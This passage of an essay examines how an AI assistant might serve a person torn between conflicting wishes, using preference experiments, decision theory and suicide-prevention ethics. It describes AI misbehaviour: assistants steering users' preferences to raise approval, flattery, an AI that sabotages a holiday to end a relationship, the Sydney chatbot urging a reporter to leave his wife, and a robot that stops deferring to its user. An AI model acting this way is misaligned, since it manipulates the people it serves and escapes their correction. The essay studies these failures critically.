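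Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as deliberate if the person broke a rule, kept breaking it after a chance to revise, and finally rejected the rule. About 43% of violations were deliberate, 19% were mistakes, and 38% were unclear from the final answers, for example when someone accepted the rule and still broke it. Among the violations that could be classified clearly, about 70% were deliberate and 30% were mistakes.

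The two experiments also differed in who could revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who had never wanted to follow it. Herweg and colleagues let everyone reconsider. If an AI knows that a woman wants her preferences to be consistent, Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures are the better guide to what she will do. If it has only noticed a cycle in her preferences, it should give more weight to Herweg and colleagues' figures.

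Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the wording. Showing people the gambles in a table that lined up the outcomes, rather than in a list, made no systematic difference. Other aspects of how an AI explains a conflict may still affect the person's answer.

All these experiments used small gambles. Switching from one gamble to another doesn't mean giving up anything a person loves, so we can learn little from the results about how many people torn between home and the sea would settle the conflict when asked.

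### Answers that change without any argument

People also change their answers when nobody has argued with them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this because developers may train AI systems on people's moral judgments, usually after asking only once. Their 404 participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, each with 60 choices between two imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many dependent children the patient had, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, shuffled so that they were hard to recognize.

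On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were less stable on harder pairs, where more features favored each patient. Participants who took longer to decide gave, if anything, slightly less stable answers.

Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. If an AI asks her twice, her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the AI explained the conflict before asking again, it might wrongly conclude that the explanation had changed her mind. If it instead asked her on five different days and took the most common answer, it would get her usual one about 94% of the time.

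Taking the most common of five answers only works if Clare has a usual answer. If she says "go" on half the days and "stay away" on the other half, the result depends on chance. The method would also be wrong for someone whose view was really developing, because her early answers would count against her later ones.

Keswani and colleagues could not always tell these cases apart. Some participants came to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut. Nobody can tell which from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too. They also suggest that the AI could point out inconsistencies to people who consider many features and keep giving different answers.

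The study is limited because the participants were members of the public rather than doctors, the patients were imaginary, and two weeks is a short time for a moral view to change.

### When the asker influences the answer

If an AI gets a better score when a person says her conflict is over, it has an incentive to end the conflict in whichever way is easiest. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Alice, who has health problems, to explain this. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

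It is already unclear which request the AI should follow. Suppose also that its developers trained it to maximize Alice's later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes on eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

Suppose, for example, that Alice would at first rate a year of encouragement at 8 out of 10 and a year of reassurance at 1, but would end up rating them at 6 and 9. An AI that maximized her final rating would choose reassurance. It wouldn't have to lie to her or override anything she said at the end, but the problem is that it would have changed the person whose rating it was maximizing.

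Asking someone to revise her wishes has the same weakness, because it treats her later opinion as the one that counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, also resembles rewarding a system for someone's final opinion. They suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Carroll and colleagues assess an AI's influence on a person by comparing her preferences with those she would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An AI could then judge its actions by the preferences she would have developed without it. But this gives up on helping her reach better preferences than she would have reached alone, which is much of the point of a good conversation about a hard decision. It may not even prevent unwanted influence, since the ambition that makes Derek a miserable poet was his own to begin with.

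Making the AI more shortsighted isn't a full solution either. It would have no reason to carry out a slow plan to change someone, but it could still do whatever gets a good response today. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommendation system shows people clickbait, which they click on at once but which makes them trust the system less later. Similarly, an AI that cared only about today's answer might press the woman torn between home and the sea to decide quickly. The researchers compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

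Keswani and colleagues present their kidney study partly as a response to calls for real data on changing preferences, including one from Carroll and colleagues. The study measures how much people's answers change when no AI is trying to influence them, and an investigator needs such a baseline to detect steering. If people normally depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, but half of them change it after talking to an AI, and nearly all in the same direction, the AI is probably responsible. This comparison would work for a large group of users, but a single change of mind by one woman could be drift, reflection or steering.

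The safest course is to remove the incentive, so that the AI gains nothing from whether or how she resolves the conflict. The AI can also argue both sides and vary which comes first. If she chooses whichever side she heard last, her answer reflects the order of the arguments.

### When there is no answer to find

An AI that asks the person to settle the conflict assumes that she can work out the answer. Ruth Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can make one of them right for her by committing to it. Suppose the reasons for living near her family and for going to sea don't settle what the woman should do. If she commits to going to sea, she gains a reason to go that she didn't have before, rather than discovering that she wanted the sea all along.

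If this is right, even a perfect prediction of her decision can't replace the decision itself. A man's girlfriend may know that he will propose tomorrow, but he isn't engaged today. An AI that predicts she will choose the sea and signs her up for a ship would be acting on a commitment she hasn't made. If sixteen of thirty simulated versions of her commit to home and fourteen commit to the sea, she still hasn't committed to either.

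On this view, a life becomes right because the woman commits to it. So even if either life could become the right one, an AI that steered her into committing to one of them would interfere with what is supposed to settle the matter.

Chang's idea helps Clare less. Frankfurt thought that nobody can end ambivalence just by willing it, so Clare might commit herself to the lunch and still be angry on the way there. But the two views are compatible, because Clare can decide to go, and have a reason to keep to her decision, without becoming wholehearted about her father.

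An AI would have to distinguish such a commitment from just another answer. The woman may say "the sea" on Tuesday and "home" on Thursday. Her answer is much more likely to last if she turns down a job near her family, tells her sister and starts learning navigation.

### What it could mean to serve a divided person

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most plans for aligning an AI with a person overlook that the person isn't aligned with herself. In their simplified model, a person has several parts that share one picture of the world but want different things, and a process that turns those wants into action. "What she wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce.

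An AI that does what she asks follows the output of her process for combining her wishes. That process is imperfect, so the AI neglects some of them. A capable AI might also learn how the process works and change it to win more approval. In one of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant works out that they would pay more attention to their job if they stopped caring about their friends, family, sports and art, and it tries to make that happen.

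Another AI might serve the parts directly and replace the person's own way of combining them with something more efficient. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner debates and decides that the person stays in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to make the couple fight and break up. The AI may be right about what the person would conclude after long reflection, but it has bypassed the person's own way of deciding, on a question they didn't ask it to settle.

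A third possibility is for the AI to learn a model of the whole person, including the conflict, and then give every part of the model more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar expect that the result may depend more on the AI's methods than on what the person originally wanted. For example, if the woman's wish for comfort is easy to represent and her feeling for the sea is complicated, the AI might amplify the wish and lose the feeling.

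Kulveit and Hadshar also find faults in the obvious remedies. Using people's preferences about their preferences can move the conflict up a level, where there may again be many stable answers. Letting simulated people deliberate for thousands of years would require an AI that was already well aligned, because a misaligned one might spoil the process. Letting the parts of a person bargain has a drawback if those parts hold different beliefs. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Critch, which shows that an efficient compromise must, over time, favor whichever party's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If the part of the woman that loves the sea is also too optimistic about the weather, her love of the sea would gradually count for less, which they call "somewhat cruel".

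They think that coherent extrapolated volition aims at the right problem, but that nobody has specified it well enough to train a system on it. They also reject leaving the problem to more powerful future AIs, because today's systems already deal in some way with people whose own wishes conflict, whether or not anyone has decided how they should.

Their example is Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that told a New York Times reporter it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married. But he also wanted a shocking story that his colleagues would remember, and he got one, so on one reading of what he wanted, the chatbot served him well. The example shows how easily almost any behavior can pass as serving some part of a person, though it doesn't excuse what Sydney did.

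### Who may settle it

The present person, her idealized self and the AI could each be the one to settle a conflict.

The present person has the best claim to settle the conflict because it is her life and these are her wishes. But she may be tired or swayed by whichever argument she heard last, and Alice was "the present person" when she made her first request as well as when she made the later one. Since the first was meant to cover later requests, the AI should at least ask what has changed. Alice has a new reason if her doctor has told her that she can eat what she likes, and the AI can then set aside the old instruction. If she is merely hungry and walking past a burger restaurant, she is in exactly the situation she foresaw when she made the first request.

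A person's idealized self knows more than she does. Nielsen and Rehbeck make a smaller version of this argument for idealization, treating a revised choice as a better guide to what someone wants because she makes it with strictly more information. Herweg and colleagues' results show the weakness in this argument. Someone can know more about a rule without seeing what might be good about breaking it, so the extra information may favor one side. An idealized person would presumably know both the rule and what might be good about breaking it.

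Even so, the idealized self has authority only if the present person accepts it. The ruined holiday shows what can go wrong if the AI carries out an idealized verdict without asking her. The AI should instead report the verdict as advice and give the reasons. It might say, "I think that after another year you would leave him, mainly because you would be less afraid of living alone." She could then agree, or point out something the AI had missed. Telling her what she will eventually want also influences her, so the AI should say how unsure it is. Some verdicts would take years to explain, and if she agreed to one of those, she would be relying mostly on trust.

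The AI can spot the conflict, lay out the options and remember what she said last month, but it has the weakest claim to choose between home and the sea, because it has no stake in her life that would entitle it to decide. A commenter on Kulveit and Hadshar's post adds that thinking and arguing about values is part of what people value. Leaving such decisions to people where possible should therefore be one of the AI's goals, not just a way to get better answers.

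A person can still authorize the AI to decide some things. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were willing to let a rule choose for them without knowing which gambles it would apply to. But those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't, and when they saw that it conflicted with their own choices, half the time they either left the conflict alone or dropped the rule. Agreeing to a rule in general is therefore weak evidence that someone will accept everything that follows from it. If a person has told her AI to sort out her inconsistencies, it can do so for pizza toppings, but it should check with her again before deciding where she will live.

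A specific permission is stronger. Suppose Clare says she can't decide about Saturday, and asks the AI to toss a coin and answer her father with the result. She is still ambivalent, and may well find out how she feels when the coin lands, but she has decided how to choose. If the coin comes up for lunch and she doesn't object, the AI can accept the invitation because she told it to.

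## Acting, waiting or holding back while the conflict remains

Even if Clare had never suggested a coin, she would still either be at the restaurant on Saturday or not. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this "decisional inescapability". He argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose before they have finished judging which option is better.

### Options that nothing beats

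Sen advises choosing a maximal option, which is one that the chooser judges no alternative to be better than. An optimal option meets a stricter standard because it must be at least as good as every alternative. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen disputes the belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until someone has found the optimal option. Suppose a donkey can't rank two haystacks. Neither is optimal, so a donkey that insisted on an optimal option would starve. Either haystack is better than starving, so both are maximal and starving isn't.

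If Clare can't rank going to lunch with her father and declining, both options are maximal, meaning that she prefers no other option to either of them, and she may choose either. Accepting and then not showing up is not maximal, because both sides of her would think it worse than an honest refusal. The strictest rule an AI could follow is to act only on what every repair of her preferences supports. This rule would stop the AI from accepting for her when she won't show up, but it would never let the AI choose between going and declining.

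Maximality doesn't help with a preference cycle. For each of the three toppings, the pizza-eater prefers one of the others, so none is maximal and a helper needs some other way to pick.

The rule also covers only what someone may choose, not who may choose it. Sen points out that preferences can depend on who does the choosing. Clare might be content with a lunch she had accepted herself, but resent the same lunch if her AI had accepted it for her. The AI could then pick an answer that looks maximal and still leave her with something worse than she could have had by choosing for herself.

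### Options that are best on some weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi sets a stricter test. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argues that people often have to choose without having balanced their values against each other, and that a rational act then needs only to be "admissible". An option passes his test if it is best under at least one weighting of the person's values that she hasn't ruled out. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives the general version, which also allows for unsettled beliefs and passes an option if it has the highest expected utility for at least one permissible combination of probabilities and utilities.

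Suppose the woman torn between home and the sea could also work on a local ferry. She would sail all day and sleep at home, but she would work long shifts on a short route.

| Option | Rating by her love of home | Rating by her love of the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 10 | 0 |
| The sea | 0 | 10 |
| The ferry | 4 | 4 |

If her love of home has weight *w* and her love of the sea has weight 1 − *w*, home scores 10*w*, the sea scores 10(1 − *w*), and the ferry scores 4 whatever the weights are. Either home or the sea always scores at least 5, so the ferry never comes first and Levi's test removes it. If each side rated the ferry at 6, it would come first whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would pass the test.

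Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, calls a compromise like the ferry rated 4 "second worst", because each side thinks it closer to the worst option than to the best. His example is two leaders who disagree about the Iraq War, with phased withdrawal as the compromise, but the same arithmetic applies to two sides of one person. Sen's rule would allow the ferry rated 4, since neither home nor the sea is better by both ratings, but Levi considers that too permissive.

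Levi's test depends heavily on which weightings are permissible. If only the two extremes were permissible, a ferry that scores 9 on both sets of values would fail, because each set has a different option that scores 10. Levi avoids this by requiring that when two sets of values are permissible, every mixture of them is too. He argues that a mixture keeps every comparison on which the two sets agree, so there are no grounds to exclude it. Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish accept the test but not this requirement. For a torn person the requirement seems sensible, since it keeps the good compromises that a helper would most want to offer her.

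Removing an option can also make another one acceptable. If the last ship has sailed and the woman must choose between home and the ferry, the ferry at 4 ranks first whenever *w* is below 0.4. Levi accepts this result. An AI that rejected the ferry in March should therefore reconsider it in April.

Several options usually survive, and Levi then allows a further test, such as security. Security favors the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The ferry would do well on this test because it never scores below 4, but Levi applies security only to the surviving options. Suppose the worst that could happen to the woman is drowning if she goes to sea and a dull job if she stays home. Security then favors staying home. That is reasonable if she is cautious about both lives, but accepting danger may be part of what she loves about the sea. An AI that used security to settle the matter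 would need some reason to think the caution was hers and not its own.

### A small improvement to both options

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) uses a simple puzzle to ask what someone should do when she can't rank two options. As with the would-be lawyer, a small improvement to either option doesn't settle the choice. Hare says this attitude may amount to "tortured ambivalence".

Suppose someone puts a contract for a job near the woman's family in one envelope and a contract for a job on a ship in another, tossing a coin to decide which goes where. The envelopes are sealed, and she sees the person add $500 to the one on the left. If she takes that envelope, she has an even chance of getting either job, and she gets $500 either way. If she takes the other, she has the same chances but doesn't get the money.

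It seems obvious that she should take the money, as Hare says in the title of his article. But one argument against it is that she wouldn't prefer the left envelope if she could see inside, however the coin landed. If it contains the job near her family, she is choosing between home with $500 and the sea, and if it contains the ship, she is choosing between the sea with $500 and home. She has no preference between the options in either case.

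*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports taking the money. Its principle is to compare gambles by their chances of each result, even when some results can't be ranked. Levi's test gives the same answer, because the left envelope has the higher expected score on every weighting. This seems right, because she has no preference between the two lives but prefers each life with $500 to the same life without it.

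Every rule for such cases has problems, though. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, which treats ambivalence as a psychological state rather than a belief about which option is better, shows that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy a handful of constraints that are each plausible on their own. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparability. Given their background assumptions, it creates a conflict between two principles. The first is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. If they are right, home and the sea may have a true ranking. The woman could still be torn, because she might not know the ranking or might not want the option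 it ranks higher.

Whichever theory is right, an AI can improve both of her options, for example by finding her cheaper insurance or getting her a medical certificate that both employers accept.

But incomplete preferences can cause losses over several steps. Suppose the woman is offered home plus $500. She swaps it for the sea, which she doesn't think is worse, and later swaps the sea for home without the money, which she doesn't think is worse than the sea. Each swap was permissible, but she has lost $500. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley examines a similar problem involving a scuba holiday and a safari, and argues that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents* discusses a rule meant to prevent such losses and points out that an agent using it sometimes has to look ahead. The AI could also remember the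 options she has turned down and warn her before she accepts something plainly worse than one of them.

### Learning from someone who can't choose

Developers often train AI systems by showing people two answers and asking which is better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this forces people to choose even when they find the answers incomparable. They prove that a perfectly rational person forced to choose in this way will appear to make mistakes.

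Their model gives her more than one set of ratings, like the two columns for home and the sea. Each time someone makes her choose, she combines the ratings using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. To an observer, this looks like random error of about

τ × |difference by one rating − difference by the other|

where τ is the typical variation in the weight. Suppose the woman gives her love of home an average weight of 0.6, with a typical variation of 0.1. Home beats the sea by 10 on one rating and loses by 10 on the other, so the apparent error is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Home's average lead is also 2 (6 against 4), and she will pick the sea about 16% of the time. If both sides of her would value a garden equally, the apparent error about the garden is zero, and she will always choose to have one. Her answers are unstable only where her ratings pull in different directions.

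Benavoli and colleagues then ask what a robot assistant would do with such answers. The robot has an idea that might improve her situation. It can carry out the idea, do nothing, or defer to her, letting her approve the idea or switch the robot off. If the robot is certain of her underlying wishes and thinks she makes mistakes, deferring is never its best choice, because it only gives her a chance to make one. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that worked from a single best estimate of the person's wishes never deferred. Forcing a torn woman to choose could therefore lead an overconfident AI to stop consulting her.

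They propose letting her say that she can't compare the options, and having the AI learn several sets of ratings instead of one. If she is rational, the AI then has no action strictly better than deferring to her. Experimental evidence also suggests that forced answers are worse data. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people rank monetary gambles without requiring them to rank every pair. About 40% said at least occasionally that they couldn't rank two gambles, and the researchers found indirect signs of this in up to 98%. When they forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals.

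The robot in this model takes no action when its actions are incomparable. That follows partly from Benavoli and colleagues' assumption that the person keeps the status quo unless something else is better. Their proof doesn't show that the status quo deserves this advantage, and the status quo may just be whatever the AI has been doing, as with the weekly bananas.

The model gives even more weight to an instruction to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues give this instruction lexical priority, which means that the robot compares tasks only after it has complied, however many tasks are at stake. A large bonus for obeying would be simpler, but enough useful tasks would outweigh it. With a bonus of 100 and tasks worth 3 each, 34 tasks would be enough.

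This preference for "stop" is much stronger than the one in Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, and it is plausible for a narrower class of cases. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown suits lexical priority because the instruction is clear and its consequences are fairly easy to manage. They say an aircraft's autopilot can shut down safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over. A vaguer prohibition is harder to rank above everything else. Since driving always carries some risk of killing someone, a robot that took "do not kill" literally might refuse to drive. Clare's wish not to betray her mother is more like the vague prohibition than a shutdown instruction.

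### When waiting is worth the cost

An AI that can't tell which option the person wants may do better to wait, if she is likely to make up her mind. Suppose the woman is equally likely to settle on home or on the sea. The life she would settle on is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 2. Waiting costs 1 and has a probability *q* of settling the conflict. Choosing now is worth

(10 + 2) / 2 = 6

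If she waits and the conflict settles, she gets 10. If it doesn't, she has to choose without knowing and gets 6 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

10*q* + 6(1 − *q*) − 1 = 5 + 4*q*

This exceeds 6 only if *q* is greater than 0.25. If the conflict is permanent, *q* is zero and waiting gets her 5 instead of 6. She pays for a delay that can't tell anyone anything. (The 6 is then only a stand-in for a life that half of her welcomes, since there is nothing she would have settled on. The delay still costs her 1.)

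Under the calculation, a deep conflict is no better a reason to wait than a shallow one. A woman who expects to decide after visiting her sister next week has a good reason to wait, even if she is only mildly torn. Someone who has been torn for twenty years probably doesn't have one.

Usually nobody knows *q*, but a conflict's failure to settle is evidence about it. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman's conflict is permanent, and otherwise a 60% chance that it will settle in any given month. In the first month *q* is 0.3, so waiting is worth 6.2, slightly more than choosing. If she is still torn after that month, the chance that her conflict can settle falls to about 29%, and *q* falls to about 0.17. Waiting another month would be worth less than 5.7, so she should now choose. An AI could agree on such a deadline with her in advance, so that she doesn't end up waiting forever without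 anyone having decided that she should.

Ambivalence can also make the wait more useful. In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx imagine Aoife, an academic torn between a job in Italy and her family, friends and partner at home. Because she wants both lives, she notices facts about both and imagines each in more detail. This raises *q*, though waiting could also be worse for her if the conflict exhausts her.

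### When a choice can't be undone

So far, the woman has had to live with whatever she chose. Now suppose that she can switch at a cost *s*, and that she is just as likely to settle the conflict after starting one of the two lives as she would be while waiting. If she settles, she has started the wrong life half the time and pays *s* to switch, so choosing now is worth

6 + 4*q* − *qs*/2

Waiting is better only if *qs*/2 is greater than 1.

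| Cost of switching | Value of choosing now | Value of waiting | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 + 4*q* | 5 + 4*q* | Never |
| 4 | 6 + 2*q* | 5 + 4*q* | If *q* is above 0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 + 4*q* | If *q* is above 0.25 |

If switching carries a penalty of 8, it gains her nothing, so the choice is in effect irreversible and the original result holds again. If switching carries no penalty, waiting is never better than acting immediately.

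If only one of the lives is irreversible, she should usually start with the other. Suppose she can leave home for the sea at any time without penalty, but can't come back once she has joined the ship. Starting at home is worth 6 + 4*q*, which is better than waiting at any value of *q*, and better than joining the ship whenever there is some chance that she will settle. This assumes that living at home won't change what she settles on. If she would come to prefer whichever life she tried, the reversible option has an advantage unrelated to what she wanted at the start.

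The severity of a mistake also matters. If both choices are final and the wrong one is worth −20 instead of 2, choosing now is worth −5 on average and waiting is worth 15*q* − 6, so she should wait if the chance of settling the conflict is more than about 7%. She should still not wait if the conflict is certain to be permanent, unless doing neither is an acceptable way to live.

Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Suppose the decision is final either way, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will take the place on the ship while the woman thinks. Waiting is then worth 5 + 2.8*q*, and is justified only if *q* is above 0.36. If Clare's father is seriously ill, putting off the lunch may mean that she never sees him again.

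An AI can often make an action easier to undo. If Aoife goes to Italy, the AI can help her rent out her flat instead of selling it, and ask her employer about a year's leave. Ventham and Coninx describe Justin Coates's view that someone can act on one desire for now and go on identifying with the other. Such a person is more likely to notice a good reason to change course, but noticing it would be of little use to Aoife if the AI had already sold her flat.

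### What people do when they are torn

People often put off a difficult choice, even if they would have taken one of the options on its own. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this in 1992 by asking people to imagine a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered one good CD player at a low price, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a better, more expensive player at a low price, 46% said they would wait. But when the second player was clearly worse than the first, only 24% chose to wait. So people were put off by having a good reason to choose each player, not by the number of options.

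Many of the people who waited would have bought the first CD player if it had been the only one in the window, so an AI would have been wrong to treat their delay as a sign that they didn't want one.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, when one of them had to get it. Each of the 15 questions gave the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of young dependents. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to name a patient.

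| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

If people ask for a coin flip only when they think the patients are equally deserving, each request should count as half a vote for each patient. The less popular patient would then get about 23% of the votes in the group that could ask for a flip, compared with only 17% in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the requests gives 11%, which doesn't match the forced choices either. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating the requests.

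If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that about 29% of the votes that went to the coin would have gone to the less popular patient under pressure. Many people who asked for a coin therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but been unwilling to choose. McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons. People may find neither option good enough, find both too good to give up, or see that each has advantages the other lacks. In a moral choice, they may also not want to "play god", and prefer that someone or something else take responsibility.

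An AI should respond differently to each of these reasons. A person who only wants to avoid responsibility might be glad if the AI chose for her. Someone who finds neither option good enough needs a third option, and for someone like Clare, having the AI choose would be an intrusion. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) also find more than one motive for deliberate randomization in *Difficult Decisions*. Some people are indifferent, some are hedging, and some can't rank the options, so a person's decision to flip a coin isn't enough to identify her motive.

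The experiments show that people value being able to leave a choice open, at least in imaginary cases where waiting has no downside, but neither shows that people who can't choose want nothing to happen. In the kidney study, flipping a coin still gave one patient the kidney. Nobody was asking to leave it unused, which both patients would have thought worse. If an AI interpreted "I can't decide between them" as "do neither", it would be choosing an option the person never favored.

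A default can also settle the matter for them. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) argues that when someone has no settled preference, nudging her towards an option imposes a preference on her instead of letting her form one. The paper accepts that such a nudge may sometimes be justified overall, and leaves open how a person could rationally settle an incomplete preference. If Clare's assistant drafts a refusal and sends it at noon on Friday unless she objects, it is nudging her towards staying away. Asking her what should happen if she hasn't decided by noon would let her choose the default too.

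### Suicide prevention and medical treatment

In suicide prevention, people already act for others who have conflicting wishes. Many people who think about suicide want both to die and to go on living. This seems to give a helper a simple reason to intervene, because keeping the person alive serves one of that person's own wishes and preserves the chance to reconsider, which death would permanently remove.

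Ventham and Coninx agree that some suicides are worth preventing, but they deny that ambivalence by itself justifies overriding someone. They think ambivalence can be a reasonable response to a complicated life, so it doesn't show that a person is failing to reason or act well. If an intrusive measure needs such a failure to justify it, it must rest on something other than ambivalence, such as facts about the desire to die. Their argument also avoids the odd result that there would be less reason to protect a person who was no longer ambivalent and was entirely determined to die, though she may be in more danger.

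More conflict can be better than less for someone who feels driven towards suicide. Ventham and Coninx cite the psychologist Craig Bryan, who recommends encouraging ambivalence in such people and limiting their access to lethal means. That gives them time in which their certainty may pass. People can move quickly between uncertainty and certainty, so a short delay may make a large difference. In the waiting calculation, *q* can be high while the mistake is final. An AI that always tried to reduce muddle could do harm here by helping someone become certain.

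Subtracting a person's wish to die from their wish to live could also mislead an AI. Ventham and Coninx report evidence that a strong wish to live protects people, while a weak wish to die is a less reliable sign of safety. Suppose one person rates both wishes at 8 out of 10 and another rates both at 2. The difference is zero for each person, but the one with almost no wish to live may well be in greater danger.

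Asking the person to settle the conflict herself isn't always safe either. Ventham and Coninx note that seeing oneself as a burden is a possible risk factor for suicidality, though research finds only a weak to moderate link. Someone who believes she is a burden may try to work out what would be best for everybody and reach a terrible answer. Ventham and Coninx therefore think helpers should guide her towards life without requiring her to become wholehearted about it. The helper then takes a side because dying would be bad for her, a reason that doesn't depend on her divided will.

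The example also tests the 2004 claim that muddle should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". As with the banana, we can't tell from the wording which side is the "no", since a person who wishes to die might ask for help or demand that nobody interfere. The two sides differ because she can later reconsider a decision to live. The claim is plausible here only if "no" means keeping her from an irreversible result.

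Even then, a demand that helpers stop deserves some weight. Holding someone against her will can frighten her and make her less willing to ask for help again, and these effects may also be hard to undo. Putting dangerous things out of reach for a while, with her agreement if possible, protects her with much less harm.

Medical treatment raises a similar problem with less extreme consequences. Ventham and Coninx point to research on patients who endorse incompatible treatments at the same time and look for ways to reconcile them. Other patients can't tell whether a wish comes from them or from their illness. Waiting may help those patients if the illness is likely to improve, but not if it is permanent.

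For the woman who clearly wants an operation and also dreads it, the effect of stopping can depend on the timing. If the operation is to repair an old knee injury, her dread should be enough to delay it, even if she can't explain it, because waiting a month would do little harm and she could still have the operation later. If she has a tumor that will soon be inoperable, postponing could take the choice away from her. If she is under local anesthetic and says "stop" halfway through, the surgeon has to make her safe before asking what she wants to do next.
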